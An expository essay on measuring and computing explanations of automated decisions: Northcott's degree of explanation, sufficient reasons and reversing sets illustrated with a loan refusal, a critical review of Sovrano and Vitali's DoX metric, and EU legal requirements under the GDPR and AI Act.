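A cause may explain only part of an outcome, which suggests measuring how much it explains. The usual measure of a cause's strength is the level of the effect with the cause minus the level without it. Northcott (2013), in *Degree of explanation*, argues that this measure leaves out the target of the explanation.

His example is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Bad weather would have postponed it, and if the Japanese government had been willing to surrender, President Truman would probably have thought it unnecessary. Both the good weather and Japan's reluctance to surrender made a large difference to whether the bombing happened that day. But the weather explains why it happened then rather than a few days later, and Japan's reluctance explains why it happened in 1945 rather than in a later year. The usual measure cannot separate these two explanations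 because it does not include the alternative that each one rules out.

Northcott's measure does. For events, the degree of explanation is

[1 − pr(outcome, given the cause)] + [1 − pr(contrast outcome, given the alternative to the cause)],

where *pr* is a probability and all other conditions stay the same. The score measures what remains unexplained, so zero is a full explanation, and a score of 1 often means no explanation at all. For the contrast with the next few days, Northcott supposes that the bombing was certain given good weather and that bad weather would have led to a bombing within those few days with a probability of 0.9. Good weather then scores 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Japan's reluctance scores 0.9, because a Japan willing to surrender would probably not have been bombed a few days later either. If the contrast is a later year, the ranking reverses. Chance also counts against an explanation: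 if good weather had made the bombing that day only 50% likely, its score would have been 0.6.

The loan model involves no chance, so every probability is 0 or 1. Northcott notes that in such cases a factor explains either everything or nothing. These are the scores for two targets, depending on which facts in the applicant's file we imagine changed:

| Facts changed | Why refused rather than approved? | Why refused on two grounds rather than one? |
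|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 (nothing) | 0 (everything) |
| Many inquiries | 1 (nothing) | 0 (everything) |
| Low income | 1 (nothing) | 0 (everything) |
| Late payments and low income | 0 (everything) | 1 (nothing) |

Suppose a model refuses an applicant on two independent grounds. Removing either one would not change the decision, so someone who scored the facts in her file one at a time would conclude that none of them explains the refusal. Scoring facts this way works only if we also test combinations of them.

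Northcott also rejects the idea that causes compete for shares of a fixed total. Suppose a plant does not grow without fertiliser, grows 2 inches with one brand, 4 inches with another, and 14 inches with both. Removing the first brand would make the plant 10 inches shorter, and removing the second would make it 12 inches shorter, so each explains most of the 14 inches and their contributions add up to 22. Shapley values always divide a fixed total, so on Northcott's account the score of 4/6 for late payments should not be read as the proportion of the refusal that late payments explain.

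### Sufficient reasons and reversing sets

Computer scientists have defined completeness more exactly for models whose inputs are lists of facts. Joao Marques-Silva and Adnan Darwiche, with their colleagues, developed much of this work. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give the definitions in roughly the following form. Let *v* be a file with values *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, and let *c* be the model's output for it. A set *A* of facts is sufficient if

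*for every possible file x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every fact i in A, then the model's output for x is c.*

A set of facts *A* is sufficient if it guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that loses this guarantee if we remove any fact from it.

The corresponding definition for changes is about possibility instead of a guarantee. A set *B* of facts can reverse the output if

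*there is a possible file x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every fact i outside B, and the model's output for x is not c.*

A minimal set of this kind can be called a *reversing set*. Researchers also call a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation" and a reversing set a "contrastive explanation" or "necessary reason."

With three yes-or-no facts there are only eight possible files, so we can check every set for the applicant by hand:

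| Set of facts | If only these stay as they are, can the model approve? | If only these change, does the model approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | No | No |
| Inquiries | Yes | No |
| Income | Yes | No |
| Late payments, inquiries | No | Yes |
| Late payments, income | No | Yes |
| Inquiries, income | No | No |
| All three | No | Yes |

A "no" in the middle column means the set is sufficient. After we discard sets that contain a smaller sufficient set, two sufficient reasons remain, {late payments} and {many inquiries, low income}. A "yes" in the last column means the change leads to approval. The minimal sets for this are {late payments, inquiries} and {late payments, income}, which match her two ways of getting approved.

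An applicant who is told only about her late payments has received a correct explanation that gives the shortest sufficient reason for the refusal. But if a second sufficient reason also applies, she will still be refused after she clears the late payments.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved that each reversing set is a minimal set containing at least one fact from every sufficient reason, and that each sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one fact from every reversing set. A change that leaves some sufficient reason intact cannot reverse the output, because that reason still guarantees it. If the changed facts include at least one from every sufficient reason, the unchanged facts do not guarantee the output, so some way of changing the others must reverse it.

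Knowing all the sets of one kind therefore lets us derive all the sets of the other. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe an admissions decision with three reversing sets: a failed interview; a low SAT score and a failed essay; and a medium grade average and a failed essay. Any sufficient reason must include the interview and either the essay, which belongs to both of the other sets, or both the SAT score and the grade average. Darwiche and Ji add that the facts have to change *properly*, since a medium grade average could fall as well as rise, and a fall would not reverse the decision.

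The relation also gives "no effect" a precise meaning. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) states that a fact belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some reversing set. If the applicant's address is in no reversing set, it is in no sufficient reason either, and the bank can tell her that it had no effect on the decision to refuse her.

### Computing the sets

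Software can find one sufficient reason by starting with the whole file and trying to drop each fact in turn, using a solver to check whether the remaining facts still guarantee the output. If the program tries late payments first, it drops them, because inquiries and income together guarantee the refusal, and it must then keep both. If it tries inquiries and income first, it drops both and ends with late payments. The reason given to the applicant therefore depends on the order in which the program tries the facts. Since every resulting letter would be correct, a bank could choose the order that gives the most convenient one.

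Reversing sets are generally easier to find, because one example of a different output shows that a change can work, whereas a sufficient reason must hold across every possible file. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* shows that sufficient reasons also require more calls to the solver. The difference is especially clear for decision trees, models that apply a series of tests and follow a branch for each result. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can compute all of a decision's reversing sets in polynomial time, but not all of its sufficient reasons. Polynomial time here means that the time grows only moderately with the size of the tree. In the loan case, a tree could test late payments, then inquiries, then income. Two of its branches end in approval, and comparing each with the applicant's file gives one of her two reversing sets.

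Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is harder still. A program can do it by collecting the reversing sets and choosing the fewest facts that include at least one from each. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can handle it in practice.

The size of a sufficient reason varies a great deal between models. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports that for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, sufficient reasons averaged 5.6 of 12 facts on one dataset, 3.7 of 7 on another and 1.7 of 21 on a third. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a small neural network and a boosted tree ensemble, another way of combining trees, on each of 21 datasets, which had about 27 facts per file on average. They tested 3,755 predictions.

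| | Tree ensembles: mean (median) | Neural networks: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in a sufficient reason | 9.0 (8) | 19.7 (15) |
| Facts in a reversing set | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |

Guaranteeing a network's output typically required a large part of the file, although at least half of the predictions could be reversed by changing a single fact. The required sets are large partly because the definition covers every possible combination of facts, including ones that no real person would have. Ignatiev and colleagues mention extensions that exclude impossible combinations.

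Computing a reversing set for a network, along with the conditions that make the reversal certain, took an average of 0.3 seconds on a laptop and never more than 28 seconds. But the largest network had only 1,121 trained parameters. Because each solver query covers the whole network, these timings are little help in predicting how long the computation would take for systems with millions or billions of parameters.

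Listing every alternative was much slower, even for the tree ensembles. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to find all the files that got a different output with the fewest possible changes. The program failed to finish within five minutes in 428 of the 3,755 cases. When it did finish, it typically found 19 such files, but in one case it found 17,697.

### Whether more detail is better

Lewis thought that, other things being equal, more correct information makes a better explanation. Woodward's early work suggests the same, because it counts information as explanatory when it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) observes that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most such questions, then detailed explanations are always better than high-level ones.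 By that standard, a printout of a network's arithmetic would explain its decision better than any letter could.

Adding detail to an explanation can make it less informative. "Late payments and a low income are enough for a refusal" contains more detail than "late payments are enough for a refusal", but it is a weaker claim because it follows from the shorter sentence and leaves open whether someone with late payments and a good income could get the loan. Removing the unnecessary fact makes the explanation shorter and more informative, which is why the definition of a sufficient reason requires it to be minimal.

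Methods for producing counterfactuals can also add unnecessary detail. For the neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues compared their reversing sets with the output of a well-known method by Wachter and colleagues. When that method reversed the prediction, it changed 20 facts on average, although two would have been enough.

Information that is not redundant still takes effort to read. Lewis's list of ways to explain badly includes giving people more than they can handle and making them hunt for the part they want. His condition "other things being equal" rarely holds, because adding information usually makes an explanation harder to take in. For the loan applicant, the extra effort is negligible. One sentence of advice can cover both reversing sets, and leaving out half of it would save her a few seconds of reading but could lose her the loan. If a sufficient reason contained 20 facts,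 or there were thousands of nearest alternatives, a complete list would be of little use to most applicants.

A single reversing set is a natural compromise for someone who wants a different outcome, because it is usually short. But short advice can depend on conditions it does not mention. Suppose another applicant has late payments, few inquiries and a low income. Clearing the late payments would get him the loan, but only if his inquiries stay few, and applying to other lenders in the meantime could add to them. Ignatiev and colleagues call the facts that must stay the same the *support* of a counterfactual. In their neural networks, the support had a median of 17 facts, compared with one fact to change. Listing all 17 would make the explanation too long, so the bank could instead mention the conditions most likely to fail before he reapplies, which here means warning him about new inquiries.

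## Supporting material and the Degree of Explainability score

Sufficient reasons and reversing sets are exact, but software can compute them only for a model whose inputs are a definite list of facts. Most of what a bank gives an applicant is ordinary text, such as a refusal letter, a help page about credit inquiries or a description of the model. Sovrano and Vitali devised the Degree of Explainability, or DoX, to score such text. It estimates how many questions about a target the text can answer, and in how much detail. The 2023 published version of *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* presents the formulas, a program called DoXpy that computes them, and two experiments.

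### Content apart from presentation

DoX applies to supporting material, the information used to explain a target. If the target is heart disease, the material could be a textbook or the web pages of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. People can turn the same pages into a one-paragraph letter, a long document or a website with clickable terms. In *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability*, Sovrano and Vitali (2022) argued for scoring the material separately from the program that selects and arranges it and the interface that displays it.

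Sovrano and Vitali separate explainable information from explanations because, on their reading of Achinstein, explaining requires an intention to make someone understand. One of their examples is the statement that an electron in a hydrogen atom emits a photon when it moves to a lower orbital. They call this "explainable information" even if the listener knows no physics. It becomes an explanation only when someone presents it in a way meant to make that listener understand. DoX measures the potential of information to explain, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

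A bank can compute the Degree of Explainability score of its help pages before it designs a website or recruits people to test one. A low score is useful at that stage, because if the pages contain nothing about inquiries, no website design will make them explain inquiries. A high score is less informative, because an applicant may still be unable to find or follow the material.

### From text to details

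A detail is a small unit of information in the supporting material. DoXpy uses grammatical clauses as details, because one long sentence can contain several pieces of information. It processes the material in five steps:

1. It analyses the grammar of each sentence and identifies the concepts in it.
2. It stores each clause as a subject, an object and a template that joins them. In a clause about angina, the subject is "angina pectoris", the object is "oxygen", and the template is "X happens when some part of your heart does not get enough Y".
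3. For each aspect of the target, it selects the clauses whose subject or object is similar enough to the aspect's name.
4. It uses a language model to convert each question into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same for each clause together with the surrounding sentence or paragraph. The model's training gives questions and their correct answers similar embeddings. The similarity between the two is therefore an estimate of how well the clause answers the question, which Sovrano and Vitali call its *pertinence*.
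5. When two clauses answer a question in nearly the same way, it discards the less pertinent one.

The program retrieves only clauses already in the material. Sovrano and Vitali preferred this to a model that writes its own answers, because such models can produce plausible but false answers.

Sovrano and Vitali extracted clauses in the same way in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*. They acknowledged that software makes mistakes in grammatical analysis, but expected these to do little harm because the templates preserve the original wording. In that study, about 60 web pages, mostly on credit, yielded roughly 57,000 clauses in this form, too many to realistically check by hand.

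Removing duplicates can change a score a great deal. Sovrano and Vitali illustrate this with a sentence stating that aspirin treats pain and reduces inflammation because it inhibits the production of substances called prostaglandins. The sentence yields four clauses about aspirin:

- aspirin treats pain and inflammation;
- aspirin treats pain;
- aspirin treats inflammation;
- aspirin inhibits the production of prostaglandins.

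In their made-up figures, these clauses score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for pertinence to "why". The second and third clauses only repeat parts of the first, so the program drops them, which lowers the total from 2.8 to 1.4. A clause can still count under more than one aspect, as the one about prostaglandins does for "aspirin" and "prostaglandins".

### The formulas

The calculation starts from a set *A* of aspects that an explanation of the target should address. The material deals with some set of aspects *I*, which may include only part of *A* and may include much else. These two sets give a formula for coverage:

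*coverage = |A ∩ I| / |A|*

Here |*A*| is the number of aspects in *A*, and *A* ∩ *I* is the set of aspects in both *A* and *I*. In the 2022 paper, Sovrano and Vitali used "coverage" for the set *A* ∩ *I* itself and defined the set of uncovered aspects as *A* − *I*.

DoX adds a measure of how well the material answers questions about each aspect. Let *D* be the set of all details in the material and *Dₐ* the details about aspect *a*. Let *Q* be a set of question forms, such as "why" and "how", and let *qₐ* be the question formed by applying *q* to *a*. The pertinence of a detail *d* to this question is *p(d, qₐ)*, a number from 0 to 1, and details with a pertinence below a threshold *t* do not count. The *cumulative pertinence* for one aspect and one question form is

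*P(a, q) = the sum of p(d, qₐ) over every detail d in Dₐ with p(d, qₐ) ≥ t.*

The next step is to average this over the aspects:

*R(q) = the sum of P(a, q) over every aspect a in A, divided by |A|.*

DoX, strictly speaking, is the whole set of these results, one for each question form. Two such sets are hard to rank, because one body of text may do better on "why" and the other on "how". Sovrano and Vitali therefore also define a single number:

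*average DoX = the sum of R(q) over every question form q in Q, divided by |Q|.*

*Q* consists of 25 question forms from linguistics. Eight are single words: what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. The other 17 are longer forms such as "what is the reason", "in what case" and "instead of what", which linguists use to describe how parts of a text relate to one another.

Suppose a bank has to explain a refusal with respect to two aspects, late payments and inquiries. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses only the questions "why" and "how", with a threshold of 0.15. Its letter has two clauses about late payments and none about inquiries. The clauses have pertinences of 0.6 and 0.4 for "why", and 0.5 and 0.1 for "how".

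For late payments, the cumulative pertinence is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for "why". For "how" it is 0.5, because the 0.1 is below the threshold and isn't counted. For inquiries, both are zero. Averaging over the two aspects gives 0.5 for "why" and 0.25 for "how", so the average DoX is 0.375. Coverage is one aspect out of two, or 50%.

The bank could now revise the letter by adding either ten more clauses about late payments or a single clause about inquiries. Each late-payment clause would have a pertinence of 0.2 for "why" and fall below the threshold for "how", and the ten would differ enough that none would be removed as a duplicate. The inquiries clause would have a pertinence of 0.6 for "why" and 0.5 for "how".

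| Letter | Why | How | Average DoX | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 50% |
| With ten weak clauses about late payments | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 50% |
| With one good clause about inquiries | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 100% |

The letter with the ten weak clauses gets the highest score, although it still contains nothing about inquiries. The list of uncovered aspects, *A* − *I*, would be more useful to the bank than either number, because it shows what is missing.

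Coverage alone can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it counts any required aspect that the material contains. In the aspirin example, all four required aspects (aspirin, pain, inflammation and prostaglandins) appear in the sentence, so coverage is 100%. But the only clauses listed under pain and inflammation fall below the example's threshold of 0.5, so both aspects score zero.

### Carnap's criteria

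Sovrano and Vitali support the design of the score with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, such as replacing "warm" with a temperature in degrees. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it for most of the same purposes. It should also be exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning useful in many other contexts. Carnap also included simplicity but considered it less important.

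In DoX, similarity corresponds to how many required aspects the material covers and how many relevant details it has about them. Exactness corresponds to pertinence, and fruitfulness to the range of questions the material can help answer. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that they use "exactness" in their own sense, to mean how precisely the material answers a question, whereas readers of Carnap usually take it to mean a lack of vagueness or adherence to formal standards.

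The correspondence is loose in other ways too. A web page about inquiries does not replace the concept of an inquiry with a better one. Carnap's criteria give reasons to care about coverage, relevance and usefulness, but they do not justify adding up pertinence rather than using some other calculation. Sovrano and Vitali also note that truth is not among the criteria, and take this to support keeping truth separate from explainability. But an explication is a proposal about how to use a word, which can be useful without being true or false. A bank's statement about why it refused someone is true or false, so the absence of truth from the criteria is a poor reason to ignore truth when assessing that statement.

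### Removing the explanation from the page

The first experiment tested whether the score falls when a system loses its explanation. Sovrano and Vitali used two systems. One is the IBM credit approval system from *From Philosophy to Interfaces*. It uses a method called CEM to list the factors that would have to change for a different decision. The other is for the staff of a medical helpline and predicts heart disease in patients. It uses a method called TreeSHAP to show how much each of the patient's measurements, such as cholesterol, contributed to the prediction.

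They converted each system's page to text and scored it with and without the output of the explanation method. As the required aspects, they listed four things the credit system is meant to convey, such as the applicant's result and the relative importance of the factors, and five for the heart disease system. They repeated the calculation with two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

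| System and language model | Average DoX without the explanation | Average DoX with it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, MiniLM | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Credit, Sentence Encoder | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Heart disease, MiniLM | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease, Sentence Encoder | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Coverage was 100% with the explanations. Without them, it was 43% for the credit system and 48% for the heart disease system. The credit system had four aspects and the heart disease system had five, so counting whole aspects could not have produced these percentages. The program probably counted the words in the aspects' descriptions, since Sovrano and Vitali describe *A* elsewhere in the paper as a collection of words. In the 2022 version of the experiment, they reported 50% and 60%, which correspond to two aspects out of four and three out of five.

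The experiment shows that the program works roughly as intended, but it is a weak test of whether DoX measures explainability. The required aspects included what the explanation methods display, and DoX is a sum of non-negative numbers, so deleting text about those aspects was almost certain to lower the score. Sovrano and Vitali call the comparison with an unexplained system exceptional and naive, and they ran the second experiment for that reason.

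The scores also depend heavily on the software version. With the Sentence Encoder, Sovrano and Vitali gave the credit page 24.00 without the explanation and 32.02 with it in 2022, an increase of a third. In 2023 the scores were 0.19 and 0.63, so adding the explanation more than tripled the score. They attribute the change between the two years to a new version of DoXpy that is better at preventing duplicates.

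### The quizzes

For the second experiment, Sovrano and Vitali reused two studies in which people answered quizzes with the help of an explanatory tool. If DoX measures explainability, people should do better on the quiz when the material behind their tool has a higher DoX score.

The first was the credit study from *From Philosophy to Interfaces*. Sovrano and Vitali kept 97 of its 103 participants after excluding careless answers. Some participants had only the bare page, which showed the decision and the output of CEM. The rest also had the interactive overviews, which drew on the extra web pages. The quiz had seven questions, such as what an inquiry is and how an account becomes delinquent. The bare page contained the answers to only two, what the system had decided and what process the bank had used.

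The second study used the heart disease system and had 89 participants, all students at an Italian university. One group saw the bare page, which contained answers to only three of the 18 quiz questions. The other groups used the three tools that Sovrano and Vitali compared in *Generating User-Centred Explanations*: a static document of more than 50 pages, the "how" and "why" tool, and the fuller tool. Each group had about 20 people.

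Sovrano and Vitali took the required aspects from the quizzes and computed DoX for the bare pages and for the larger bodies of material. The three heart disease tools used the same material, so they share one score.

| System and language model | Bare page | With the extra web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, MiniLM | 0.50 | 7.45 |
| Credit, Sentence Encoder | 0.22 | 6.41 |
| Heart disease, MiniLM | 0.17 | 8.65 |
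| Heart disease, Sentence Encoder | 0.09 | 9.03 |

They then compared people's answers to the questions that the bare page could not answer. On the credit system, participants with the overviews did better than those with the bare page (p = 0.007). On the heart disease system, all three tools beat the bare page, with p-values of 0.003 for the static document, 0.02 for the "how" and "why" tool and 0.0002 for the fuller tool.

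The result for the static document is the most informative of these. People did better with it than with the bare page, even though it was no more interactive and was not designed to be easy to use, so the extra content evidently helped.

### What the quizzes can show about the score

The experiment was meant to show that DoX measures how much the content can explain. Three features of the experiment's design make this hard to establish, though there is little doubt that content helps people answer questions.

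Sovrano and Vitali took the required aspects from the same quiz they then gave people to measure the outcome. A body of text got a high score if it had many clauses about the subjects of the quiz. They defend using the same quiz by arguing that it defines what users need to know. This is reasonable if the quiz represents the needs of real users, but they chose the questions themselves. The experiment also cannot show how well DoX would predict performance on questions that were not used to compute it.

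The comparisons also left out the questions that the bare page could answer. This was consistent with the hypothesis, which predicted an improvement only on tasks that the added information covers. But only one group's tool contained the answers to the remaining questions, so almost any sensible measure of content would have predicted the direction of the result. Sovrano and Vitali's original result, on all seven credit questions, was weaker but still significant.

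The most serious difficulty is that the evidence does not separate DoX from length. The richer tools had about 100 times as much information as the bare pages, so a count of pages would have ranked the materials in the same order as DoX. For the heart disease system, the score from the Sentence Encoder rose about a hundredfold, roughly in line with the amount of information. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare texts of equal length with different scores, or add a lot of irrelevant text and check that neither the score nor people's answers improve.

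In the credit study, according to Sovrano and Vitali, participants with the bare page were allowed to search the web for answers, and many did. The bare page's score of 0.50 therefore understates what they could read. People using the tool did better than those with the whole web, which is to the tool's credit, but this advantage must have come from how the tool selected and arranged information, which DoX is designed not to measure. The 2021 paper describes a person marking each quiz answer right or wrong, while the 2023 paper describes the same quiz as multiple-choice with automatic marking.

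Sovrano and Vitali also found a correlation of about 0.62 between DoX and quiz results, but with a p-value of about 0.38, it could easily have arisen by chance. They do not state how many pairs of scores they used. The reported values fit four pairs, one for each combination of the two systems with poor or rich material, because with four pairs the p-value for this kind of correlation always equals one minus the correlation. Although nearly 200 people took part in the studies, the test of whether DoX tracks performance therefore rests on about four observations. Sovrano and Vitali accept that the correlation is not significant but still write that their results "clearly and undoubtedly" support the hypothesis, which is much too strong.

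Another gap is that the score shared by the three heart disease tools includes information that users of one tool could not reach. The tool limited to "how" and "why" gave no access to the answer to one quiz question, about tests for bad cholesterol, although the tool's underlying material contained it.

DoX also doesn't measure the effort of using the material. In the credit study, people with the overviews tended to take longer and be less satisfied, though neither difference was significant. They were significantly more likely to find the tool cumbersome (p = 0.004). Sovrano and Vitali suggest that learning takes effort and that participants paid to complete a test have little reason to enjoy it. An applicant with a loan at stake might be more patient, but she would still have to search the extra pages for the part she needs.

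### The choice of aspects

The two experiments also show that the score can depend heavily on the list of aspects. With MiniLM, the heart disease page with its TreeSHAP output scored 0.79 on the list of what the system was meant to convey, but only 0.17 on the list taken from the quiz. Both figures are correct, because the page does what its designers intended but is little help to someone who wants to know what angina is.

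Sovrano and Vitali reply that although a person may choose the list *A*, the score is still objective relative to that choice. This is true in the sense that anyone who runs the same program on the same text with the same list will get the same number, which makes DoX easier to reproduce than a survey of opinions. But it does not settle who should choose the list, so a score is of little use unless the list comes with it and someone other than the bank can object to the list.

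### An unbounded scale

Average DoX has no maximum, because each additional relevant clause can increase it. The formula therefore gives no basis for judging whether a score of 0.83 is good or bad. Sovrano and Vitali considered dividing by the number of details, but nobody can know how many details all possible material about a target would contain. They also rejected taking the mean pertinence of the details present, because it would not allow a fair comparison between a short text and a longer one. Adding a correct but less pertinent clause would lower the mean even though the reader had lost nothing.

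These are good reasons against a mean, but there are other ways to bound the score. One is to count only the most pertinent clause for each question about each aspect, which would cap the score at 1 and stop padding from raising it. The original letter in the example would then score 0.275, with or without the ten extra clauses about late payments, and the letter with the clause about inquiries would score 0.55. The disadvantage is that a thorough treatment of an aspect would score no higher than one good clause, whereas DoX is supposed to reflect the level of detail. This matters less to a bank looking for gaps in its letters than to a publisher comparing two textbooks.

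### Equal weights

The average gives every aspect and every question form the same weight. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that some matter more, and cite Liao and colleagues as a sign that "why" is often the most important question. They keep the simple average because choosing weights is difficult and partly subjective, and suggest that software might learn better weights in future.

Equal weights are also a choice, and an odd one here, because "whose" counts as much as "why" in the assessment of a loan refusal. Questions about reasons also count twice, because the list contains both "why" and "what is the reason", which Sovrano and Vitali treat as the same question when they define question forms. Their earlier overviews avoided some of this repetition by assigning each answer to only one question form, starting with the most specific. DoX has no such rule, so one clause can add to the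 totals for "why", "how" and many others.

### Dependence on the language model

Language models estimate pertinence, and the results give some reason to doubt that they distinguish well between question forms. The credit page with its CEM output exists largely to tell customers why the bank refused them, but the Sentence Encoder gave it 0.67 for "when" and 0.41 for "why". MiniLM gave it between 0.77 and 0.87 for all eight single-word forms, including 0.78 for "where", although a loan refusal has little to do with places. These scores seem to depend mainly on whether a clause is about the right subject, and only slightly on whether it answers the question. If so, average DoX is closer to a count of relevant clauses than its formula suggests.

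Sovrano and Vitali reply that, with both models, the scores went up whenever they should have. They suggest that differences between models may even out over many aspects, details and question forms, and that a thorough assessment might use several standard models. The models did agree on direction, but the comparisons were so lopsided that a crude measure would also have gone up each time. The models agreed less on the size of the increase. For the credit system, the extra web pages multiplied the score by about 15 with MiniLM and about 29 with the Sentence Encoder.

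The score also depends on the threshold. In 2022, Sovrano and Vitali used 0.15 for the Sentence Encoder and 0.55 for a different model, and in 2023 they used 0.15 for both of their models. They found these values by trial on the same two systems they used to evaluate the score. In the example of the three letters, a threshold of 0.55 would remove all ten weak clauses. The letter that mentions inquiries would then come first with 0.30, and the other two would score 0.15 each. A bank that could set the threshold could therefore decide which letter scores highest.

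### The assumption that the material is true

The definition of DoX assumes that the material is correct, and its formulas do not lower a statement's score for being false. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge this and recommend using DoX only together with other measures that can check correctness. They also point out that science has produced high-quality explanations that turned out to be false.

Measuring coverage and truth separately is sensible, but the assumption that the material is true is safer for some parts than for others. Anyone can check a web page's definition of a credit inquiry against other sources. The output of CEM or TreeSHAP is a claim about what a particular model did, and checking it requires testing the model. DoXpy examines only text about the model, so its score is least reliable for these outputs, which are also the hardest for an applicant to check.

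### Where the score is useful

Sovrano and Vitali recommend DoX mainly as an early test during development. It is inexpensive, and they expect a tool with a low score to do badly in a user study too. They accept that it cannot fully replace user studies, because tools with the same score can differ in how well they work for people. They have not determined what score would satisfy a legal requirement.

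When the score is used this way, most of the benefit comes from listing the aspects and finding which ones the material leaves out. The average also indicates depth, which is useful when the texts are similar in length and the same version of the program scores them all with the same settings. The average does not support comparisons between a loan system and a medical one, and Sovrano and Vitali's hypothesis covers only texts about the same target.

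They mention one later use outside explainable AI, an interactive textbook on legal writing, and report that prioritizing the most explanatory content improved students' understanding. The code for DoXpy is public, so other researchers can test the score on their own material. Ecosyste.ms' *DoXpy*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, lists seven stars (users' bookmarks) and two copies made by other developers. These numbers are not evidence of wide adoption, though people can use the program without adding to either count.

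## Required content in law and standards

A bank that scores its letters against its own list of aspects can choose a list on which they do well. Legislators can take that choice away by stating in law what an explanation must contain, but they do so in varying detail. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2021), in *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning*, identified four kinds of content that rules on automated decisions demand. Here they are with what the bank would have to tell the refused applicant:

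- the main features used in the decision ("late payments");
- all the features used ("late payments, inquiries and income");
- how the features combined to produce the decision ("late payments were enough for a refusal, and so were many inquiries together with a low income");
- an understandable account of the whole model (the one-line rule).

An explanation can meet either of the first two requirements by simply listing factors. But the applicant also needs to know how the factors combine to see that clearing her late payments will not get her the loan.

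### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation that makes such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require this around the time the organisation obtains the data, and Article 15(1)(h) requires it again when the person asks, normally within a month. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation gives anyone a right to such an explanation.

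In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice decided that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

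An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the agency had met its duty, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. The next court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

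The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets the Court's standard. The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

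Such a statement is a counterfactual. For the loan applicant, it would have to describe a combination of changes, since no single change would have led to approval.

The words "actually applied" require faithfulness. The Court held that if the agency's real profile of CK differed from the "equal weighting" result it had reported, the agency must explain how it reached the real one. The Austrian court had also asked whether the explanation must contain enough information for CK to check that it is true, but the Court's answer includes no such requirement. Officials are more likely to do the checking. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled this out.

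The judgment's English text requires that the person can understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". These two requirements correspond to separate items on Bibal and colleagues' list, all the features and the combination of features. The press release is not binding, but the ruling itself requires an account of the procedure and principles for using the data, which a list of the data alone would not provide.

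The GDPR duty is in force. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of digital law. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in mid-August that the European Parliament was still considering the draft.

### Two duties in the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets out what the developer of a high-risk AI system (the "provider") must tell whoever uses it (the "deployer"). High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A bank that bought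 a credit-scoring model would receive these instructions, but its loan applicants would not.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published online in the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*), a person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The applicant can therefore ask about the bank's procedure as well as the refusal. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so the right can apply when an employee makes the final decision using the model's output.

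Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the article's practical effect, since the GDPR already has an equivalent right. The overlap grew in 2023, when the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But an employee who gives the score only moderate weight could still make a decision covered by Article 86 but not by the GDPR right.

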